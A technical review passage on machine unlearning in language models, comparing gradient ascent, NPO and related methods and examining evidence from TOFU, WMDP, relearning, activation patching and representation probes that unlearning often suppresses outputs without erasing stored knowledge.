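The token version, BS-T, replaces each target token with a mixture in which the target gets weight $1-\mu$ and the model's $k$ most likely tokens share weight $\mu$ in proportion to their probabilities. Training then lowers the log-probability of the whole mixture. The sequence version, BS-S, samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set, so they become targets too.

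At the level of the logits, BS-T weakens the squeeze without reversing it. If the $k$ likeliest tokens have total probability $P_k$, the upward push on any of them other than the target changes from $\eta p_i$ to

$$\eta\, p_i \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{P_k}\right)$$

The best setting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was $\mu = 0.2$ with $k = 10$. When the top ten tokens hold almost all the probability, this setting removes only about a fifth of the push. Yet the measured probabilities of the most likely answers fell steadily under both versions. For BS-T, this is presumably because the weights are shared, so pushing down one answer also pushes down similar ones.

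The results below come from Llama 3.2 1B on the 10% TOFU task and from Zephyr-7B on WMDP. The TOFU forgetting score combines four measures of memorisation, and a higher score means more forgetting. The WMDP columns show accuracy, where chance is 0.25. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, measures how much general knowledge the model keeps. All the unlearning methods used a retain loss.

| Model | TOFU forgetting | TOFU usefulness | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
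|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement is in the knowledge the models retain. NPO already matches the retrained model's forgetting score on TOFU, even though its answers still reveal facts, so reducing leakage could barely improve this score. The language-model judge should measure leakage better, and Li, Wang and colleagues report that their methods score higher on it. But the judge's instructions define a similarity score of 5 as both "success" and "identical meaning", so the higher scores are hard to interpret.

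The answers do change. BS-T answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in "the Taiwanese dialect" and credited Williams with a new book, "The City That Lights Out". BS-S produced the title "The Streetpiece That Split", and its answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language ended in phrases such as "agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language".

These outputs no longer reveal the facts, but both versions of bootstrapping still train on output probabilities, and all the reported metrics measure outputs. No relearning test or probe supports the claim of more thorough removal. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, both versions reduced verbatim and factual recall to exactly zero, while a model retrained without the books scored 0.14 and 0.30. A model that scores lower than one trained without the books has learned to avoid certain answers, which does not meet Deeb and Roger's criterion for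 erasure. Until someone tests bootstrapping for erasure, it is better described as wider suppression.

Two other remedies choose more explicitly where the probability should go. Xu and colleagues train the model on vague but relevant replies, for example that fans can reach an author through "conventional electronic communication channels". Zhai and colleagues instead push the $K$ largest logits towards a common value $c$, using the loss

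$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}K}(z_i - c)^2$$

In the worked example, this would even out the probabilities of the target and the synonym, so neither could replace the other as the likely answer. But Zhai and colleagues apply it only to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, arguing that this is enough to "sever the causal generation link". The later tokens get no forgetting signal, so the model may still complete the phrase if a user supplies its beginning.

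### Why gradient ascent ends in nonsense

Paraphrases do not survive long under GA, because it goes on to damage the whole model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured this damage with a quantity they call the G-effect. Let $\mathcal{R}(D)$ be the ordinary loss on some data $D$ and $\mathcal{L}_u$ the unlearning loss. The G-effect is the dot product of their gradients:

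$$e = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u$$

A small unlearning step of size $\eta$ changes $\mathcal{R}(D)$ by about $-\eta e$, so a negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse on $D$. Ideally, the G-effect should be strongly negative on the forget set and close to zero or positive on everything else.

They computed the G-effect for Llama-2-7B as it unlearned 5% of TOFU over about 60 steps. Under GA, the G-effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000, and the G-effect on the other data followed a similar course on a similar scale. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. The values later returned towards zero, but this did not mean that the model was recovering, because each value describes only the current step and the earlier damage remained.

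The G-effect was largest in the first third of the layers and much smaller in the middle and final thirds. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, hardly contributed. The output layer, which turns the final vector into logits, had a large effect that did not settle near zero, which suggests that it kept rescaling the logits to lower a loss that has no minimum. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take the large effect in the early layers as a sign that GA distorts general knowledge there more than specific knowledge in later layers. But a large G-effect in a layer shows only that changes there strongly affect the loss. To find where unlearning altered the recall of a fact, researchers have to swap layers between models.

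Wang, Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to a factor of $1/p$ in the GA gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

As a token becomes less likely, the factor $1/p$ grows, so training concentrates on tokens the model has already stopped producing. The gradient with respect to the token's own logit stays bounded, because the derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ and its factor of $p$ cancels the $1/p$. The resulting gradient has magnitude $1-p$, which approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero.

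Applying such a push to hundreds of forget-set answers at once could explain the repeated "always". Raising the logit of a single word after every prompt lowers the probability of all the forget-set answers, and it requires no knowledge of any author. This explanation is a conjecture, but the collapse did extend beyond the forget set. In Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model also answered "always" when asked who wrote *Norwegian Wood* or which city the Acropolis is in.

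The damage depends on how much the model must forget. With a retain loss to limit the damage, GA reduced Llama-2-7B's usefulness score from 0.63 to 0.54 when forgetting 1% of TOFU, but to zero when forgetting 5% or 10%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then tried weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by $p^\alpha$ and so weakens the update as the token becomes unlikely. This kept usefulness at 0.62 on the 10% task, but it does not stop the model from paraphrasing the answer. In Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison, a model unlearned this way still answered that the author writes in English and kept the phrase about reaching a broad audience.

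### Telling leakage, nonsense and loss apart

An unlearned model that no longer reproduces the original answer may have lost the knowledge, or it may be paraphrasing the answer or producing nonsense. Common metrics don't distinguish these outcomes because they mostly measure whether a particular string has become less likely, and it has in all three cases.

ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer above a correct one. "She mainly writes in English" scores 0.20 because it shares only three words with the original fifteen-word answer. Repeating that answer with "French" in place of "English" would score above 0.9, although it gets the fact wrong. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports a similar mismatch after NPO on the 5% TOFU task. Extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes an answer word for word, fell from 0.727 to 0.100, while a judge-based paraphrase score fell only from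 90.5 to 47.5.

Nonsense is easier for a person to spot, but it can score very well on perplexity, a standard measure of fluency. Perplexity is low when each token is predictable from the ones before it, as in endless repetition. On KnowUnDo, a dataset of invented private details, Xu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.33 after GA with a retain loss, compared with 8.60 for the original model. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the same GA outputs at 1.01 out of 5.

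Xu and colleagues' own measure, the knowledge forgetting rate, counts an answer as forgotten if it omits or contradicts the key details. GA produced nonsense, which omits those details, so it scored a perfect 1.00. NPO's scores depended on the retain loss. With ordinary training on the retain set, it scored 0.99 for forgetting and 1.12 for fluency. With a retain loss that kept the output distribution close to the original model's, it scored 0.82 for forgetting and 4.65 for fluency.

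A fact can disappear from a model's top answer and still turn up in repeated samples. Li, Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so never shows the alternatives. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearning does not make language models forget under probabilistic decoding, where the model samples from its whole distribution.

A model that mostly produces nonsense may still hold the knowledge it was trained to forget. Xu and colleagues converted their unlearned models from float16 to bfloat16, another 16-bit number format, which stores each weight less precisely. The forgetting rate fell by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO. Most outputs were still unreadable, but some now revealed private details. Rounding the weights cannot add facts to a model, so those details must already have been there.

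## Why fine-tuning changes behaviour before it changes stored knowledge

The softmax explains where an answer's probability goes, but not why so much of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. A gradient step can change every weight in a model, including those that store the targeted facts, and studies of ordinary fine-tuning suggest that enough steps eventually destroy those facts. The model's outputs change much sooner, though, and many unlearning runs may end after the outputs have changed but before the facts are destroyed.

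### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning typically learns a wrapper, a small change on top of an existing capability that alters how the model uses it. They studied small transformers whose abilities they could specify exactly. They trained some on strings generated by an artificial grammar and built others with Tracr, which compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights.

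In the main task, a model that had learned to count the letter *a* in a string was fine-tuned to count *b* instead. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could either learn to count *b* or use the shortcut of counting *a* and adding one. For a test string with four *a*s and one *b*, a model that counts *b* answers 1, while a model that uses the shortcut answers 5. When pretraining had included very little *b*-counting, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings where the shortcut gave the right answer.

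When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, it could count *a*s again and became worse at the new task. They had chosen these neurons for their effect on the old task, but deleting neurons can hardly create an ability to count, so the rest of the network must still have had it. Linear probes could also recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations.

Further training on the old task also revived it. This took 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of *b*-counting and about 3,000 when it had not. A comparison model learning to count *a* for the first time needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the advantage was large when pretraining had included plenty of *b*-counting but modest otherwise.

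A test on simple English stories is closer to unlearning. Jain and colleagues trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two fine-tuned models and a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. All three started this retraining at the same level.

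| | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories, and the differences at 30 steps could be partly due to chance. The training loss shows the same pattern more clearly. It fell within 30 to 300 steps for the fine-tuned models and never got as low for the comparison models.

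The counting task may favour wrappers, because the model can take a shortcut that needs the old ability. In the Tracr models, the attention pattern changed only when Jain and colleagues removed the shortcut and used the higher learning rate. But larger models show similar results without a planted shortcut. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) identified 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%, and afterwards the same 72 heads alone achieved 72% or 73%. The remaining improvement required additional heads.

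Fine-tuning seems to build more new circuits when the model has fewer existing ones to reuse. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that new circuits emerged when models were fine-tuned on mathematical tasks they had initially done badly, mainly through changed connections between components. Unlearning does not normally require a new skill, so the wrapper account fits unlearning better than it fits those tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) interprets the evidence on fine-tuning in general as pointing to mostly shallow edits.

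### A language with deleted rules

The wrapper experiments show that old abilities can survive fine-tuning, but not how long they last. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's behaviour and its internal representations through very long runs.

One study used the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language in which hidden symbols expand level by level into pairs of lower symbols, ending in visible tokens. Each hidden symbol has several interchangeable expansions. Suppose the hidden symbol P can become "ab", "cd", "ef" or "gh", each a quarter of the time, and no other symbol can become any of these pairs. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise P from "ef" as easily as from "ab". Deleting the rules that produce "ef" and "gh" leaves "ab" and "cd" as the only expansions of P in new text, but a model trained on the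 old language may still decode "ef" as P.

In the main experiment, the language had four levels of rules, so each sequence was 16 tokens long. Each level had 24 symbols, and each symbol had six expansions. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full language for a million steps. They then deleted three of every six expansions and continued training on the restricted language for up to ten million steps, with the ordinary next-token loss. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the data, but the loss had no term penalising them.

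A generation probe measured behaviour by sampling sequences from the model, identifying which rules had produced them, and counting how often the model had used a deleted rule. In the small example, this means counting how often the model writes "ef" or "gh".

A representation probe measured whether the model still recognised the deleted rules when it read them. It took a sequence $x$ written with permitted rules and made a copy $Rx$ in which a deleted rule expressed one of the hidden symbols, as if "ef" had replaced "ab". It then compared the model's hidden vectors for the two:

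$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here $\hat h$ is the final hidden vector at the second-to-last token, standardised so that its $d$ coordinates have comparable scales. A value near 1 means the model represents "ef" and "ab" as the same thing. For comparison, Luo and colleagues replaced the hidden symbol with a different one, which shows how low the value falls when the meaning changes.

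Use of deleted rules fell from one half to almost zero at every level, starting with the lowest. The representation probe stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. Similarly, linear probes trained only on permitted rules could identify a hidden symbol from a deleted expansion until late in the run.

The model also still used this knowledge. When the context contained deleted rules but the next token followed a permitted one, its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the representation probe's score began to fall. In a separate test, the model was given the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules and had to complete it. It usually interpreted the first half correctly but continued with permitted rules, so a prompt containing deleted rules was not enough to restore the old behaviour.

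### Why outputs change first

Luo and colleagues explain the fast change with a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. Suppose that pretraining has already produced a separate feature vector for each hidden symbol $h$. If $p_h$ is the model's current distribution over next tokens when the context indicates $h$, and $q_h$ is the distribution in the fine-tuning data, the first gradient step changes the logits by

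$$\Delta z_h = \eta\, c\, \pi_h\,(q_h - p_h)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_h$ the frequency of $h$ in the data, and $c$ a constant that depends on the size of the feature vectors. The change is proportional to the difference between the new probabilities and the old ones.

Suppose the context indicates that P comes next. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "a", "c", "e" and "g" a probability of 0.25 each as the next token. In the restricted language, "a" and "c" each have probability 0.5, and "e" and "g" have probability zero. The first fine-tuning step therefore raises the logits of "a" and "c" and lowers those of "e" and "g" by the same amount. The model already has a feature that recognises when P comes next, so suppression relies on this existing knowledge and does not have to change it.

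The same reasoning predicts how quickly rules at different levels disappear. When a context and the next token are connected only through a symbol $\ell$ levels up, many combinations of rules can link them, so deleting some rules changes the token's probability less. If each of $v$ symbols keeps $k$ of its $m$ expansions, the typical squared change in probability is about

$$\frac{k^{-\ell} - m^{-\ell}}{v}$$

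If the time to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to the size of this change, that time should grow roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$. With three expansions kept, suppression should take about 1.7 times as long for each further level, which matches the experiments. Pretraining needed about six times as much data for each further level near the top of the hierarchy, because the model first had to discover the hidden symbols.

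The explanation is well supported only for the lowest level. When Luo and colleagues trained a first-order approximation of the network, in which the features stay fixed, it suppressed the lowest rules on schedule but the higher ones too slowly. Some change in the features must therefore speed up suppression at higher levels, even though the deleted expansions keep their meaning. It is not yet known why the formula still predicts the right times at those levels. Whether real models behave like the simplified one seems to depend on the task. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves as if the features were fixed when the task is phrased as predicting a missing word.

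### Why representations erode later

After the model has adapted to the restricted language, the average gradient is small, but gradients from individual batches still differ, so the weights keep moving. Luo and colleagues argue that these random movements gradually damage the representations of the deleted rules.

Their evidence comes from how the two changes depend on the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates keep the same sign, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the signs are random, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is only $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

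$$t_{\text{push}} \sim \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \sim \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

A distance that takes 100 steps when the updates all push in the same direction takes about 10,000 steps when their directions are random. Reducing the learning rate to a third should make the steady movement three times slower and the random movement nine times slower.

Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates $\eta$ between 0.00003 and 0.0003. The time to suppress the deleted rules scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time to lose their representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$, so a lower learning rate slows both changes and widens the gap between them. Late in training, the weights' distance from their starting values grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$.

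This kind of drift is possible because many settings of the weights give the same outputs. If noise moves the weights to a setting with worse outputs, the gradient pushes them back, but nothing opposes movement between settings that are equally good. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) derives this behaviour for a simple linear network, whose hidden representations slowly rotated while its performance stayed stable. Representations of inputs that appeared more often in training drifted more slowly.

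*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) showed that noise can also move the weights steadily in one direction, over a number of steps that again scales as $1/\eta^2$. The learning-rate results alone therefore can't distinguish random wandering from a directed drift caused by noise, though the growth of the distance as $\sqrt{t}$ favours wandering.

Continued suppression of the deleted rules did not cause the damage to their representations. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the loss to ignore any incorrect token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest one, meaning that its probability was less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but their representations eroded exactly as before.

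They also changed the drift directly. Sufficiently strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, made the model lose the representations sooner. A pull towards the original weights made the model lose them later, and a strong pull preserved them for the whole run. Neither change affected how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, so suppression must need only a small movement of the weights.

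In a single run, the model was retrained on the full language at different points in fine-tuning. After its behaviour had changed but before its stored knowledge had, it relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. By the end of fine-tuning, it relearned only the topmost rules faster. But relearning had begun to slow while the linear probes were still almost perfectly accurate, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to reverse that first. Slower relearning can therefore result from deeper suppression as well as from lost knowledge.

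### From grammars to text and facts

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model, training it first on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then only on English. French almost disappeared from its output well before step 100. To test whether the model still encoded the meaning of French sentences, they compared its representations of normal sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became similar only after about step 100, a sign that the model no longer encoded the meaning.

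The relearning results agree. A model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, while one taken from step 1,000, just 1% of the way through the 100,000-step run, needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. English and Turkish, which have less in common, gave similar results. The order of events was the same as in the artificial language, but the gap was much smaller. Luo and colleagues used only one fine-tuning seed for each direction and varied the learning rate only in the artificial language.

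They also fine-tuned two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that used only one style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation "in limited cases". However, a formatting habit is very different from knowledge of a fact.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To see whether it had lost the facts, they retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did for unlearning. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when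 they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of the run.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) offers a reason why so many facts can disappear at once. Questions about different facts share much of their internal representation, so a gradient step on one fact also affects the others. The changes common to the training examples add up to a single shift that affects every fact, while the changes specific to one fact accumulate much more slowly. The shared shift favours the new answers and hides the old facts without mixing them up with one another.

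One experiment tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on new facts. The single largest component of the change in each weight matrix should contain most of the shared shift. Removing that component restored most of the old facts that fine-tuning had hidden, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

Palit and colleagues, who disagree in part with Luo and colleagues about the slow change, argue that an old fact erodes because its representation drifts towards the answers of similar new facts. This drift comes from the interference of new learning, which pushes in a consistent direction, and not just from noise. The two accounts are compatible, because the restricted language contained no new rules that could interfere with the old ones. So how fast stored facts erode may depend on how much new material the training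 teaches.

### How far this applies to unlearning

All these experiments used ordinary training on new or narrower data instead of GA or NPO, so they support conclusions about unlearning only by analogy. The closest evidence concerns DPO. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies in which later training reused what pretraining had built, including one that found that DPO bypasses an ability without removing it. NPO is DPO without the preferred response, so it may well do the same.

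GA and NPO push explicitly against the unwanted answers, which should make suppression even faster but could also damage stored knowledge sooner than noise would. In ordinary fine-tuning, the downward push on an incorrect token is proportional to its probability, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. This is probably one reason switching off the downward push made so little difference to the representations. Under GA, the push does not fade. If it keeps the same direction, the weights move in proportion to $t$ rather than $\sqrt{t}$, and GA may destroy the knowledge along with much of the model.

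NPO falls between GA and the loss used by Luo and colleagues, because its push fades gradually. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 3,000 times less likely than in the original model still receives about 62% of GA's push. The loss used by Luo and colleagues would have stopped pushing by then, so their result does not rule out that NPO's continued push erodes knowledge.

A retain loss is more likely to protect the hidden knowledge. It keeps the model close to its old behaviour on other text, which may limit how far the weights move, somewhat as the pull towards their original values did. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found something similar in image classifiers that learned one task after another. Replaying a small sample of old images was enough for a linear probe to still tell the old classes apart, but the classifiers needed far more replay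 to keep naming them correctly. The comparison is loose because the replayed samples included the old classes, whereas a retain set leaves out the facts to be forgotten.

Unlearning runs can be very short, which also favours suppression. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained for about 60 steps on TOFU, and Lee and colleagues ran GradDiff for 100. The bilingual model, at a learning rate of 0.00006, lost its French output before step 100 and began to lose its French representations after about step 100. If the scaling laws from the artificial language carried over, the same changes at one sixth of that rate would come before step 600 and after about step 3,600. A run of 1,000 steps at the lower rate would end between the two changes. The models, data and losses all differ, so this is only an illustration of how an unlearning run could be long enough to suppress a fact but too short to erase it.

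Some unlearning runs seem to do more than suppress knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes reversible from irreversible forgetting in unlearned language models, and reports a case that appeared irreversible although the model had not collapsed. It attributes the difference to how widely the parameters change, since small changes near the output can make a model fail a test while leaving its internal features intact.

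## Which layers and neurons an unlearning run changes

Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour long before it damages stored knowledge. If unlearning works the same way, it should change the parts of the network that turn a recalled fact into an answer more than the parts that store the fact. Researchers test this by comparing each layer and neuron before and after unlearning.

### Repairing an unlearned model piece by piece

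Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed comparison of this kind in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, unlearn well-known subjects such as Harry Potter and diabetes. For each subject, they used 6,000 passages from OLMo's pretraining data or from a replica of Llama's. They tried two methods, DPO and a version of GradDiff whose retain loss keeps the output distribution close to the original model's.

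Each transformer layer adds the outputs of its attention and its MLP to the hidden vector $X^\ell$ it receives:

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^\ell + A^\ell + m^\ell W_V^\ell$$

Here $A^\ell$ is the attention output, the rows of $W_V^\ell$ are the MLP's value vectors, and $m^\ell$ contains the coefficients that weight them. A change in any of the three could cause an unlearned model to give new answers. Hong and colleagues excluded the output layer from the comparison because its weights had barely changed (a cosine similarity above 0.999), though they concede that even a small change there might matter.

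They used activation patching to separate the three causes. They ran the original and the unlearned model on the same question, copied selected activations from the original into the unlearned model, and let the unlearned model finish the computation. If the old output returns, the copied activations account for at least part of the change. Value vectors are weights, so for these they copied the original weights instead. They patched five neighbouring layers at a time.

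Their Knowledge Recovery Score measures how much of the change a patch reverses:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(L^{\text{patched}}, L^{\text{original}})}{\text{MSE}(L^{\text{unlearned}}, L^{\text{original}})}$$

$L$ is the next-token logits, and MSE is the mean squared difference, averaged over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions about a subject. If a patch reduces the MSE from 5 to 1, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the original logits.

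| What was copied from the original model | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, with the coefficients held fixed | about 0.08 | about 0.2 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

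Restoring attention also changes the inputs to the later MLPs, which changes their coefficients. When Hong and colleagues held the coefficients fixed, most of the benefit of restoring attention disappeared. Restoring only the coefficients still gave 0.8 or more, so most of the change in output passes through the coefficients of the last few layers.

### What a successful repair proves

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors alone and changes how the model calls on it. A small example shows how far the scores support this. Suppose one memory has a coefficient of 2 and a value vector that adds 3 to the right answer's logit per unit, so it contributes 6 in total. Unlearning could reduce that contribution in three ways:

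| What unlearning changed | Contribution | After restoring the value vector | After restoring the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, from 2 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Value vector, from 3 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The measured scores match the first row. The score for value vectors could not rule out damage to them on its own, because a small coefficient can hide a damaged value vector, as in the last row. But restoring the original coefficients restored the output, which could hardly have happened if the value vectors in the last layers had been badly damaged.

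Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers supply much of what a model recalls about a subject. The model computes the coefficients in its last layers from the hidden vector that reaches those layers, so the coefficients depend on the earlier recall. Copying these coefficients from the original model therefore gives the unlearned model the result of a recall step that it may no longer be able to perform.

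Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, showed that copied hidden states can supply knowledge that the receiving model lacks. They copied states from a model that knew certain answers into an oracle model that had never learned them. The oracle could not produce the answers by itself, but it produced them from the copied states. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found the same problem with image classifiers. They amplified features of a forgotten class in the middle layers, using the original network's activations as a guide. With most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, the networks recognised the class again. But so did a network retrained, from a general pretrained checkpoint, on the other classes only. Its accuracy on pictures of birds rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%, presumably because general pretraining had taught it what birds look like and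 the amplification supplied the rest.

The patches may also have repaired some general damage, since Hong and colleagues found that GradDiff, DPO and NPO all changed the models' answers to unrelated questions as well as the targeted ones. The score compares raw logits, so it rises when a patch reverses any shift in them, including a uniform shift that the softmax would cancel. The scores are good evidence of where the output change arises, at least for DPO and GradDiff, the two methods they patched, but much weaker evidence that the unlearned model still knows the fact.

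Patching in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original, avoids importing the answer. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes a procedure that patches hidden states this way and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. It compares this drop with the drop caused by states from a model trained only on the retain set. If unlearning has erased the fact, the two drops should be about equal. If the unlearned model's states still contain the fact, the drop is small. *Representational Inertia* (2026) uses a different control, a direction computed from the unlearned model alone, and recovers part of the lost accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Some knowledge therefore survives, to a degree that depends on the method.

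### Where the activations begin to differ

Hong and colleagues did not include NPO in their patching experiments, but in *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an NPO-unlearned model's activations with the original model's at every layer. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Enron emails until it had memorised people's contact details, then applied 19 unlearning methods.

Their measure of similarity was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of one layer in the two models, with a row for each input and the average subtracted. In its common linear form,

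$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

After NPO, the similarity stayed above 0.98 until it dropped sharply at layer 24 of 28. Other methods that train on outputs also changed the activations only near the end. RMU reduced the similarity to 0.83 at layer 20, but Chen and colleagues had set it to scramble layer 20 and to update only the layers from there on, so the location of that drop is little evidence of how RMU behaves in general.

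They then fine-tuned the models on 50 examples and counted how many private details each could produce. The results below are for unlearning runs that used 20% of the private records, and the tests used those same records. The last column shows scores on questions about news articles, knowledge of which the models should have retained.

| | Details produced before fine-tuning | Details produced after fine-tuning | News score |
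|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| GA | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

The most informative comparison is between NPO and the retrained model, because both went through the 50 examples three times. NPO's model produced more than four times as many details as the retrained model, so it still held many of them. GA and RMU needed ten passes to reach the figures shown. RMU's result was close to the retrained model's, but RMU's model had lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news, and a damaged model may be slower to train.

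These relearning results are stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because CKA can miss the deletion of a fact. Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, which encodes the fact. Removing the second direction still leaves a CKA of 0.99995. Someone's email address probably accounts for very little of the variation in a layer, so a similarity of 0.98 is compatible with either erasing it or keeping it.

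Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing more layers would remove more. They trained the model to match the activations of the base model, which had never seen the emails, from a chosen layer up to the output. Later fine-tuning recovered 34.1% of the details when the matching began at layer 20 and 49.1% when it began at layer 24, which fits the idea that late changes are too shallow. But depth evidently isn't the only factor. Fine-tuning recovered 47.8% when the matching began at layer 16, which covers the most layers, because the activations drifted back towards those of the original model in later layers.

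### Does the gradient favour late layers?

These late changes may occur because the gradient of the forget loss is already largest in the late layers before unlearning begins. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, measured each network region's share of the gradient's squared length in ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier rather than a language model. The last two of the four main blocks, together with the output layer, accounted for about 92% on CIFAR-10 (ten image classes) and about 81% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They used the ordinary loss on the forget set, but GA only reverses the sign of that gradient, so the shares are the same.

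The gradient on the retain set was similarly distributed, at about 95% and 79%, so the concentration is not specific to forgetting. It may only reflect the number of weights in each region. ResNet-18's blocks grow with depth, and the last two blocks and the output layer contain about 94% of the network's weights, so they would have about 94% of the gradient's squared length even if the gradient were equally strong for every weight.

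A transformer's layers are all the same size, so this explanation does not carry over to language models. The limited evidence suggests the opposite pattern. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the G-effect on the forget set, which under GA equals minus the squared length of the gradient. It was largest in magnitude in the first third of Llama-2-7B's layers. They measured it while the model was collapsing, so the gradient could be different at the start of training.

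The change in late-layer activations may occur even if the gradient isn't concentrated in those layers. Each layer adds its output to what earlier layers pass on, so many small weight changes can add up and become noticeable only near the end. CKA compares activations, not weights, so it cannot distinguish this buildup from an edit to the late layers alone.

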